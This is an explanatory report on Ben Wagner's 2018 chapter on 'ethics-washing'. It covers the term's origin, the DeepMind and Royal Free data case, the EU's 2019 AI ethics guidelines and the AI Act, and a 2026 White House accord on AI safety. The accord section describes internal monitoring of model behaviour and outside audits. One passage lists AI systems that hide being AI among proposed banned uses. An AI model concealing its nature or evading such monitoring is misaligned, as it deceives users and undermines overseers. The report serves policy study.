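# Ben Wagner's "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" (2018) and the origin of the term "ethics-washing" in AI policy

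## What is Wagner's chapter, and did it coin "ethics-washing"?

Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), subtitled "From 'ethics-washing' to ethics-shopping?", is a five-page book chapter on technology policy. It discusses the habit among governments and companies of offering "ethics" where one might have expected a law. Wagner thought this was becoming an easy way to avoid regulation, and he proposed six minimum criteria for telling a serious ethical commitment from an empty one. As people now use the term, ethics-washing means displaying a commitment to ethics that one's conduct does not match, often in the hope of keeping regulators away. Wagner did not coin the word or claim to have coined it, though his chapter often gets the credit. In his first note, he points to Chris Marsden, a British professor of internet law.

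Wagner was then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, where he directed the Privacy and Sustainable Computing Lab. He wrote the piece for a seminar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that marked ten years of *Profiling the European Citizen*, a 2008 volume on what happens when machines sort people by their data. It appears on pages 84 to 88, including notes and references, of *Being Profiled*, an anniversary sequel on the seminar's theme edited by Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues (2018). In the abstract, Wagner calls the piece a "provocation". This was probably the book's term for its contributions, since Sylvie Delacroix also uses it for hers. The piece was long enough to raise a dispute but left him little room to prove his case.

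Wagner cites an event of 29 May 2018, and one of the editors dated her introduction December 2018, so he finished the text between those dates. More than one version circulated. An undated summary by the Danish group DataEthics.eu, *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, quotes a passage that places an anecdote about Google DeepMind at the Conference on World Affairs 2018, while the printed chapter has only "a conference panel".

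### Codes, laws and rights

Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules without a statute. A trade body might publish a code of conduct and expel members who break it, but no court will fine anybody for the breach. Under binding law, a legislature makes the rules, and regulators and courts can penalise a company whether or not it agreed to them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply on 25 May 2018, is the obvious example from Wagner's field. Under co-regulation, the state supervises or backs rules that industry helps to write. Marsden's *written evidence (IRN0080)* responded to a House of Lords inquiry that framed the choice for the internet roughly as one between self-regulation, co-regulation and imposed regulation.

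In the EU, fundamental rights are the rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, including human dignity, privacy and freedom of assembly. The Charter has had the same legal force as the EU's treaties since December 2009. It binds the EU's institutions, as well as member states when they implement EU law. Within that scope, a person can rely on it in court. An ethics code may use the same words, such as "respect for human dignity", without giving anyone a legal claim.

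Such codes were multiplying when Wagner wrote. In early 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that advises the European Commission, listed several initiatives in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. They included a policy paper on "Ethically Aligned Design" from the engineers' association IEEE, a United Nations telecoms summit on "AI for Good", and the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which had hundreds of signatories. The group also listed a draft declaration from Montreal, open to public comment online, and in-house codes at IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported at the time that DeepMind had set up an Ethics and Society research unit with outside fellows, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

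In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published a report on AI, and the *Sun*, a British tabloid, ran a headline about it. Parker, in *UK wants to lead the world in tech ethics*, took the headline as a sign of "peak hype on tech ethics", but the number of documents on AI ethics kept growing. A year later, *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), put the number of recommendations on AI ethics from the previous two years at more than 70. By late 2022 an online inventory held 167 documents, according to *The (Business) Ethics of AI Regulation* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2022).

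### Where "ethics-washing" came from

Wagner attaches a note to the word "ethics-washing" in the chapter's title. The one-line note cites Chris Marsden at the "20th FIPR Conference" in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, with a link to a video starting at 1:08:20. Wagner seems to have picked up the word there, though he does not say that Marsden invented it.

Marsden had been professor of internet law at the University of Sussex since 2013, and self-regulation was his subject. The event was less of a conference than the note suggests, as FIPR (2018) billed it as the organisation's twentieth birthday. FIPR, the Foundation for Information Policy Research, is a British body founded on 29 May 1998, in the run-up to a new surveillance law. The day's three panels covered encryption and interception, health data, and the road "from personalised ads to personalised warfare", and AI ethics was not on the programme.

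The journalist Wendy Grossman spoke that day and later wrote a column about it, *The three IPs* (Grossman, 2018). The column reports remarks by many speakers but mentions neither Marsden nor the term, so he may have been speaking from the floor. It does include a complaint, close to Wagner's theme, that the trouble with DeepMind was less that it had done bad things than that outsiders could not be sure it hadn't.

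The case for Marsden rests on a recording and on Wagner's reference to it. No earlier use with a firm date has turned up, so 29 May 2018 is the earliest defensible date for the word, and Marsden is its earliest named user. He may have coined it, but he could easily have been repeating something he had heard. Two people could also have come up with it independently, because English speakers had been forming such words from "whitewash" for decades. "Greenwashing" dates from 1986, and "pinkwashing" and "sportswashing" came later.

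Wagner's chapter never defines "ethics-washing" or "ethics-shopping". He uses "ethics-washing" in the title and twice in the body, first when he asks how to keep the two practices from becoming the default way of dealing with ethical frameworks, and again near the end, when he remarks that both are increasingly common. He does state a thesis about substitution, that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'", and illustrates it with DeepMind and the Commission. A reader can infer a meaning from this thesis, but it leaves open whether ethics-washing requires an intention to deceive, whether a sincere but toothless code counts, and whether a government can do it.

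Later writers filled the gap with different definitions. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) writes of companies that publish guidelines to "wash away" concerns about their policies. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) glosses the term as "ethical white-washing" and includes the avoidance of costly regulation in its meaning. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tests whether ethics has become "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", and a company could fail that test even with no law in prospect. DataEthics.eu went furthest, using a definition as the headline above a summary of Wagner's argument, so a casual reader would take the definition for Wagner's.

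### The wandering sense of "ethics-shopping"

The origin of "ethics shopping" is better documented. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) used the phrase in its statement of 9 March 2018, in a passage about uneven national rules. Some countries were already passing laws, on self-driving cars for instance, while others had not begun. The EGE warned that such "regulatory patchworks" could lead to ethics shopping, meaning that AI development and use would move to regions with lower ethical standards. A company would choose a location much as it might choose a tax jurisdiction. In response, the EGE wanted a common ethical and legal framework.

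Wagner cites the passage but distorts it. He writes that the EGE saw a danger of ethics shopping "in the approach followed by the European Commission", meaning the plan to turn fundamental rights into voluntary ethics guidelines. But the EGE's statement came first, since the Commission had announced, in words Wagner himself quotes, that its guidelines would build on that statement. The EGE was also complaining that Europe had no harmonised approach, not that its approach was too soft. The connection Wagner had in mind is understandable, since voluntary guidelines do nothing to stop a firm from moving, but the EGE did not make it.

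Later, Wagner's use of "ethics shopping" shifts again. He raises the worry when he asks how anyone is to choose among "the many ethical frameworks out there". Here the term means that a company picks a framework, which it can do without relocating.

That second sense is the one that Floridi made explicit in May 2019. He defined digital ethics shopping as the malpractice of mixing and matching principles from the available codes so as to justify, after the fact, what one was doing already. The proper course would be to measure one's behaviour against a public standard and change it. He conceded that much of the variety on offer was a matter of wording. He still thought the risk real, because loose wording lets people read into a principle whatever suits them. Shopping was the first of five risks on his list:

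| Risk | What the actor does | Floridi's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Picks or adapts principles to fit existing behaviour | Clear, shared public standards |
| Ethics bluewashing | Makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to look more ethical than it is | Transparency and public education, later certification |
| Ethics lobbying | Exploits ethics to delay, weaken, replace or avoid good and necessary legislation | Good laws and enforcement, and exposure of the lobbying |
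| Ethics dumping | Exports research that would be unacceptable at home, then imports the results | Ethical conditions on public research money, certification of products |
| Ethics shirking | Does less of its ethical duty wherever it wrongly thinks the return is lower | Clear allocation of responsibility |

What the EGE originally meant by "ethics shopping" now mostly falls under "ethics dumping". The European Commission coined the latter term in 2013 for research that organisations carry out in countries with weaker rules because they could not do it at home. Floridi's example is a company that trains face-recognition software on personal data outside the EU, in a way the GDPR would forbid, and then brings the finished software back in. He noticed the overlap between the terms and described a firm that moves its research to a less demanding place as a "geographical variation" on ethics shopping.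 Readers who see "ethics shopping" in a text on AI policy therefore have to check which of the two meanings it has.

Floridi's list also separates practices that "ethics-washing" tends to lump together. Bluewashing concerns appearances (he chose blue because "greenwashing" was already in use), and a company can do it even when no legislature is considering a law. Ethics lobbying requires a law to fend off, so it is much closer to Wagner's title. Floridi did not oppose self-regulation as such. He held that it cannot replace the law but can usefully add to it where no law exists yet, where an existing law needs interpreting, or where something is legal but still wrong. He objected to ethics lobbying partly because the mere suspicion of it discredits honest self-regulation. He proposed the EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* as the public standard that would make ethics shopping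 harder, and disclosed that he belonged to the expert group that wrote them. Wagner had used the same guidelines, while they were still being planned, as his main example of the problem.

### How the credit went astray

Gibea and Uszkai state that Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the same EU expert group and then publicly attacked its work, coined "ethics washing" in 2019. He could not have coined it then, because the word was already in Wagner's title in 2018. The website AI Myths attributes the term to the 2019 backlash against ethics guidelines, but it gives the form "AI-ethics-washing", and the date could be right for that form.

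The oddest attribution is in Seele and Schultz (2022), who credit Wagner with coining "machinewashing", a word that does not appear in his chapter. They treat it as a near-synonym of "ethics-washing", so they most likely transferred the credit for coining that term, which was itself mistaken.

None of this is very surprising, since Marsden's remark comes an hour into a video and Wagner acknowledges it in an endnote. Metzinger gave an insider's account, which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* uses as a leading example of the practice. Few people now credit anyone for the term. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* explains the concept by citing three works from 2020 and 2022, none of them by Wagner or Marsden, and Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, assumes that most people already know the term.

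The complaint behind the term "ethics-washing" is much older than the term. In a later article, Wagner and a co-author traced it back almost forty years to the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who had objected to a "turn to ethics" that glossed over conflicts of power.

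## How does the chapter argue that ethics was replacing regulation?

Wagner writes that nearly all policymakers agreed that "something must be done" about technology but were confused about what to do and how. Ethics filled the gap because it could pass for a concrete policy. It was the "easy" or "soft" option for governments that could not or would not regulate, and it gave some meaning to companies' existing self-regulation.

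He then argues that a framework meant to go beyond the law also gives people an opportunity to ignore the law. A company that talks about its higher standards may never address whether it complied with the law. Wagner adds that enthusiasm for ethics grew in parallel with resistance to any regulation at all, but he does not try to show that either trend caused the other.

Wagner objects to the use of ethics in place of law. The chapter is not an attack on ethicists, though its title makes it sound like one. He concedes that many proponents of ethical approaches "think long and hard" about them, and that his description doesn't do them justice. He wants law and ethics to work side by side, above all in product design, where he thinks ethical design and "privacy by design" (building data protection in from the start) lead to much the same practical advice.

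Wagner begins with a company, but his main example is a public authority, the European Commission. This makes the charge more serious, because the Commission normally proposes EU legislation, whereas a company that publishes a code of ethics could not have passed a law instead.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

At a conference panel in 2018, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. By Wagner's account, she took no responsibility for the company's "data protection scandal", in which 1.6 million people's health data was shared without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead.

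The data came from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs three hospitals. In September 2015 the Trust agreed to send identifiable patient records to Google for Streams, an app that would alert clinicians to acute kidney injury. According to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the first transfer took place that October and a live feed ran until 29 September 2017. The patients did not know about the transfer, and nobody asked for their consent. The Trust also did not use a statutory procedure that lets hospitals share confidential records without consent in specific circumstances. The contract let the companies use the data for more than direct patient care.

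In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Its press release on the ruling, *Royal Free* (2017), lists what the Trust had to do next, including establishing a proper legal basis for the project and commissioning an audit. The ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000, but it asked the Trust to sign an undertaking instead. The ICO objected to DeepMind's processing of the records during safety tests, yet it held the Trust responsible and treated DeepMind as a "data processor" acting on the Trust's instructions. Critics disputed that label and said DeepMind was arguably a joint controller of the data.

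The number of patients whose data was used in the tests remained in dispute. Google gave evidence that it was only 200 to 300, and the Court of Appeal found no need to settle the point. In May 2018 the Trust's solicitors concluded that the Trust had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing the app could count as direct care. The National Data Guardian, an official watchdog for health data, did not accept that.

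So the panellist was partly right. The regulator had put the legal blame on a public body, but that body was a hospital trust, not the government. Her colleagues had been more forthcoming the year before. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, also noted that the findings were about the Royal Free, but they admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the rules around patient data and thought too little about its accountability to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote.

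A critic's summary of one panellist's remarks, without a transcript, can't establish DeepMind's position, and the company had published a different one. The anecdote does show that someone on an ethics team could talk at length about good conduct without answering for a legal failure, but it doesn't show ethics replacing regulation. A data protection law was in force, and the regulator applied it after a year-long investigation, regardless of what DeepMind was saying about ethics.

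The law did little for the patients, however. Andrew Prismall, who had been treated at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 11 December 2024. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains that everyone in a representative action must have the "same interest", so the claim had to work even for the member with the weakest case. The judges imagined a patient who had made one unremarkable hospital visit and posted about it on social media. Because that patient would lose, the whole action failed.

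The Court of Appeal stressed that it was not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims against the companies, and both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if brought in time. Still, the case complicates the contrast Wagner relies on between enforceable law and unenforceable ethics, because it shows that a legal right can be very hard to enforce.

### Two proposals about cyberattacks

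Wagner also sees a wider tendency to push the state aside. He mentions the Internet Governance Forum, an international venue for discussion that has no means of implementing anything, and two proposals, one from Microsoft and one from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Both proposals are about attribution, or working out who carried out a cyberattack, rather than AI.

The Microsoft proposal gives states a larger role than the "comparatively minor" one Wagner describes. *From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016) called for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. At a minimum, the body would have to include representatives from the countries with permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

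Wagner describes the RAND proposal correctly. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study that Microsoft sponsored, recommends leaving states out of the new organisation. It argues that this would make the findings more credible, because governments often accuse each other for political purposes and keep the evidence secret. The organisation would publish its findings and leave enforcement to others. Keeping governments out of an investigation in which they may be suspects is very different from exempting an industry from the law.

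The Microsoft paper contains better evidence for Wagner's thesis, but he doesn't mention it. Charney and colleagues warned of "great risk in moving hastily to apply new laws to cyberspace" and wanted governments and companies to develop and implement norms first, so a large company really was arguing for norms ahead of binding law.

### Potential fundamental rights

Most of the argument therefore rests on the example of the European Commission. In 2018 it announced that it would develop draft AI ethics guidelines "on the basis of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights". Wagner asks why, if the Charter was the basis, the Commission didn't simply call for fundamental rights to be implemented in digital technologies.

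Wagner worries that once the Commission restates a Charter right as voluntary ethical guidance, people have a version of it that nobody can enforce. The Commission threatened stricter regulation, but it did not say what would trigger a law or what the law would contain.

In this kind of arrangement, which political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, private actors regulate themselves because the state might otherwise do it for them. Wagner calls rights in this position "potential fundamental rights". Someone harmed by a breach of the guidelines would have no legal recourse. He also thought the Commission would probably act only after companies had violated the rights often and publicly. AI ethics would then be a "quasi-binding instrument" that became binding only after enough violations.

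A legal right remains law when a guideline restates it, though. If an AI system processes personal data, the GDPR applies to it whatever a guideline says. "Potential" accurately describes the guideline's voluntary version of the right, but not the legal right itself. The legal right is weakened only if people treat the guideline as a substitute for it, as when a minister decides that the guidelines have dealt with the problem, or a firm checks itself against them and never consults its lawyers. Both are easy to imagine, but Wagner documents no case of either.

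Wagner derives a paradox from this. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, might sincerely want applicants' rights to be secure. If the whole industry follows the guidelines, the Commission sees no need for a law, the rights stay voluntary, and the company's next chief executive can drop them. But the rights become enforceable if companies break the guidelines often enough. Wagner asks whether a company that believes in the rights should therefore start violating them, to show how absurd the arrangement is.

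The paradox is weaker than it looks. The threat of legislation gives companies that dislike legislation a reason to behave. Only a company that wants a law faces the dilemma, and it can ask for one publicly without harming anybody. A legislature can also act on a forecast of harm instead of waiting for violations to accumulate.

The complaint about vagueness still holds. If the Commission doesn't say what would trigger a law, a well-meaning company can't tell how much compliance is enough. It also bears costs that a careless competitor avoids, though both face the same threat of legislation. Wagner makes the modest and sensible demand that the Commission specify the conditions for legislating and what the legislation would look like.

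### The Charter and the call for binding law

Wagner leaves out the legal answer to his question about implementing the Charter. The Charter mainly binds public bodies, so the EU usually has to pass legislation to turn a right into duties for private companies, as it did for data protection with the GDPR. The Commission could not have bound the AI industry just by calling for respect for the Charter. This answer supports Wagner's argument about as much as it weakens it, because if rights usually apply to companies through legislation, guidelines without legislation leave the gap that worried him.

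The GDPR also limits Wagner's thesis. He praises it as a much stronger approach, based on fundamental rights, and finds the contrast with AI policy "particularly confusing". The GDPR already applied when his chapter came out, so ethics was at most replacing a law written specifically for AI, not regulation across European technology policy.

Wagner is wrong to complain that the EGE's principles, on which the Commission meant to build, bring in "completely unrelated aspects such as sustainability". Article 37 of the Charter covers environmental protection and refers to the principle of sustainable development. Wagner could be defended on the grounds that Article 37 directs EU policy and does not give individuals a right to claim, but that hardly makes sustainability unrelated. He is right to complain that the principles cover freedom of expression but leave out freedom of assembly.

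More importantly, the EGE had asked for work on binding law. It offered its principles as a first step towards guidelines that might be a basis for "global standards and legislative action". Under the heading of the rule of law, it wanted a clear allocation of responsibility and "efficient mechanisms of binding law", and urged governments to clarify who is liable when an autonomous system causes damage. It ended by calling on the Commission to investigate whether existing legal instruments were adequate or new ones were needed.

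The EGE, then, saw ethics as preparation for law. It had advised the Commission to pursue ethical principles and legal work together, but the Commission promised only guidelines in the announcement Wagner quotes. Wagner could have used this contrast, but he treats the EGE's principles as part of the confusion.

### From guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission's expert group delivered its ethics guidelines in April 2019. In February 2020 a Commission white paper set out options for binding rules. That October, EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Negotiators from the Council and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act is binding law and sets stricter duties for systems that pose greater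 risks.

Not every duty applied when the Act entered into force. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects amendments made in 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
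| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for certain older systems to meet a transparency rule on synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally due 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally due 2 August 2027) |

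The two postponements come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. Stand-alone high-risk systems include hiring and credit-scoring software, where a bad decision can easily affect someone's fundamental rights. As of early December 2026, companies therefore have binding duties under much of the Act, but the rules for these systems, which are the part closest to Wagner's concerns, are still a year away.

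Wagner called it "urgently necessary" to specify what legislation would look like, and the Act largely does so, though late and not yet in full. Its passage does not prove him wrong, because he didn't predict that ethics would keep AI law away for good. The Act does less to address his complaint about legal recourse, because it relies mainly on duties that public authorities enforce against companies, and much less on claims that individuals can bring themselves.

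It is still unclear whether ethics delayed the law. The two years between the guidelines and the proposal could have been lost time, or normal preparation for the first law of its kind, with the guidelines as a trial run. Settling the question would require evidence of what officials would otherwise have done, such as a draft law they shelved because guidelines were on the way, or lobbyists' letters citing the guidelines as a reason to wait. Wagner offers no such evidence, and he could hardly have had it in 2018.

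The reasons for the 2026 postponement are easier to trace, and ethics was not prominent among them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only given itself more time. The terms she reports from the debate are "simplification", "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". By then, politicians who wanted to delay regulation could say so fairly openly, without presenting a code of ethics as the alternative.

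## How do the six criteria for credible ethics work in practice?

Wagner calls an approach that meets his six criteria "thick" and contrasts it with "thin" approaches. He gives each criterion a line or two and doesn't explain what would satisfy it, so the second and third columns below are an interpretation.

| Criterion | What would count as passing | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Early and regular participation by all relevant outsiders | The people a technology affects join before the main choices are settled, and stay involved | A company consults its friends, or shows the public a finished text |
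| Independent external oversight, which need not be public | Someone the organisation does not control checks its conduct against its promises | The organisation marks its own work |
| Transparent decisions, with reasons | Outsiders can find out who decided what, and why | Lobbying settles the matter in private |
| A stable, non-arbitrary list of standards | The list survives when it becomes inconvenient, and its authors can justify what they put in and left out | Ethics shopping, in the sense of picking principles to suit oneself |
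| Ethics does not replace fundamental or human rights | The text treats rights as law that applies regardless | People come to see a legal right as a voluntary promise |
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, especially when the two conflict | A reader can tell which one the organisation will follow | A company appeals to its ethics when the law is awkward, and to the law when its ethics are |

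These six criteria are a minimum, so a scheme could meet all of them and still be bad. On a strict reading, a scheme that misses even one is thin.

The six criteria apply to schemes based on human rights as well as ethical ones, so a company can't avoid them by renaming its ethics code a human rights policy. Wagner names the GDPR as close to "thick", though he doesn't go through it criterion by criterion. It clearly fits in part, since independent authorities supervise compliance. The last two criteria hardly apply, because a statute that protects a fundamental right is not a voluntary substitute for it. The GDPR is strong largely because it binds companies, but none of the six criteria requires a commitment to be binding.

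### Scoring the EU's 2019 guidelines

The Commission's AI guidelines were still only a plan when Wagner wrote that they fell short on many of his criteria. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group released the first draft on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. The scores below are this report's own application of his criteria to the final version, and he might have scored it differently.

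The guidelines narrowly meet the participation criterion, because they involved outsiders early and regularly. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) invited comments through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for stakeholders. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports more than 500 comments. Outsiders could then test the checklist at the end of the guidelines, and over 450 had registered to do so by the autumn, according to Molavi Vasse’i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

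The balance of the group was much worse. In *No red lines*, published in English by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 with the lobby associations. They found only four experts in ethics, ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and no academic specialist in data protection. The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, through an employee, a lobby association and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Wagner asks for engagement with "all relevant stakeholders" but does not specify their proportions, so a group that is half industry can still pass.

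The guidelines fail the oversight criterion. Klöver and Fanta point out that a company that violates them faces no legal consequences. The guidelines mention "auditability", but they appoint no auditor, and a company can work through the checklist by itself. The expert group that wrote them was formally independent of the Commission, but that does not provide independent supervision of the companies that adopt them.

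The guidelines do badly on transparent decisions because of what happened to the "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, said that he and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft them. They held several workshops, and their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated facial recognition, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Molavi Vasse’i notes that the forbidden uses became "critical concerns".

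Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta a similar story. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, as the person who made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Both witnesses were on the losing side, and Metzinger was defending his own draft, so their account of who pushed for the removal and why deserves some caution. Molavi Vasse’i relies on what Metzinger told a newspaper, so she is not a third witness. But anyone can check that the term is gone. The public learned about the dispute from interviews with disappointed members, whereas under Wagner's third criterion the group itself should have explained the decision.

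Pressure for deletions also came from outside industry. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if a section on long-term risks stayed in. The section shrank to a footnote recording that some members took possibilities such as artificial consciousness seriously and many others thought them unrealistic, so readers can at least see that members disagreed. The group also scheduled a summary of the main consultation comments with its replies. The process was therefore not wholly opaque, but it fails on the red lines, which were the most important decision.

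The guidelines meet the criterion of having a stable, justified list. They derive four principles from fundamental rights (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turn them into seven requirements, including privacy, transparency and accountability. Molavi Vasse’i finds the two lists partly redundant and doubts that the world needed another set, with more than 80 already in print. But the overlap with other sets counts in the guidelines' favour here, because an arbitrary selection would be less likely to match other bodies' choices. Metzinger is harsher, and in extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* he calls the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. He also considers the guidelines the best document on the subject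 anywhere. Klöver and Fanta, who are critical of the process, found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes.

The guidelines guard surprisingly well against substituting ethics for rights, at least on paper. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and all three are necessary. A footnote that Molavi Vasse'i quotes in full explains that fundamental rights are legally binding, so complying with them belongs to the "lawful" part. As moral entitlements that people have whatever the law says, the same rights also belong to the "ethical" part. This almost directly answers Wagner's fear that the Commission was turning rights into optional ethics, because the footnote keeps the legal right intact and adds a moral reading to it.

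There is modest evidence of substitution in practice, because work on ethics displaced work on regulation for several months in the expert group Wagner was worried about. The group's second task was to recommend policy, including how to regulate AI. Klöver and Fanta report that it broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. They observe that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The Commission wanted the recommendations by June 2019, and the group published them on 26 June, which suggests that the interruption reduced the time for discussion but did not delay publication.

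The guidelines only partly meet the last criterion, which concerns conflict between the commitments and the law. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* notes that the final version covers existing legislation and tensions between ethical requirements more fully than the draft. The guidelines make clear that ethics does not excuse a company from the law, but they give much less guidance on what to do if the law requires something that the ethical principles forbid, because they only ask society to try to bring the two into line. Molavi Vasse’i also complains that they offer no way to settle conflicts between rights, such as data protection and the freedom to conduct a business. She argues that human rights law already has a method for this and that without one the stronger party tends to win.

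The failure on oversight is enough to make the guidelines thin. Wagner reached the same verdict in 2018, but his main complaint was the confusion of rights with ethics, which the final text handles better than almost anything else on his list.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the follow-up commitments list as SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The document has one page of text and one of signatures.

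*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

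The accord included no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

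Several of Wagner's criteria can't be scored yet. The scores in this table are an original application too.

| Criterion | Score, early December 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Cannot be scored for the drafting; weak since | Companies and officials set the December dates between them |
| Oversight | Promised | Each company hires its own auditor, and no date exists for the auditors to finish |
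| Reasons | Cannot be scored | Auditors report to a board committee; only the roadmap is something the companies must "announce" |
| Standards | Cannot be scored before 31 January 2027 | The minimum standards are still to come, and are internal to each company |
| No substitution for rights | No evident failure | The four layers concern safety and do not restate anyone's legal rights |
| Relation to law | Weak | The accord allows that laws may eventually make sense; the four layers include no rule for conflicts |

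The outside auditors could put the accord ahead of the EU guidelines, which have no oversight. Wagner requires oversight to be external and independent but "not necessarily public", so a private audit firm qualifies if it is independent. That is hard to judge in advance. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) observes that the accord names no auditors. An auditor that depends on its client for next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) rightly asks who audits the auditors, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because the company she runs sells accredited AI assurance.

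The accord also shows a gap in Wagner's list. No criterion addresses whether a voluntary commitment is holding off a law that a legislature might otherwise pass, though that is the worry in the chapter's title. The accord is a very clear case of a voluntary commitment standing in for regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising industry self-regulation in response to a run of AI safety failures. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Yet the accord doesn't fail any criterion on that account, because the fifth forbids ethics from replacing *rights* and the sixth deals with laws that already exist.

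Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with Amodei's reading because it mentions possible later laws, but nobody has specified what would trigger one, and Wagner criticised the same vagueness in the Commission's threat to legislate.

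### What a scheme can get away with

The two examples show how much the result depends on the judgment of the person applying the list. The list has no thresholds, so people can disagree about whether a committee with half its members from industry has too many. It also has no weights, so a missing auditor counts the same as an unclear sentence about conflicts of law. A company and its critics could score the same scheme in good faith and reach opposite results.

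The oversight criterion is the weakest. Wagner asks for "a mechanism", and a panel that meets occasionally and writes advice would qualify, even if it had no power to stop anything or to get an answer. Most of the other criteria also concern how an organisation sets up and describes its commitments. A company with good drafters could satisfy them on paper and then ignore its own rules, which is what ethics-washing usually means. In Wagner's defence, a journalist can apply most of his criteria without access to the inside of the company.

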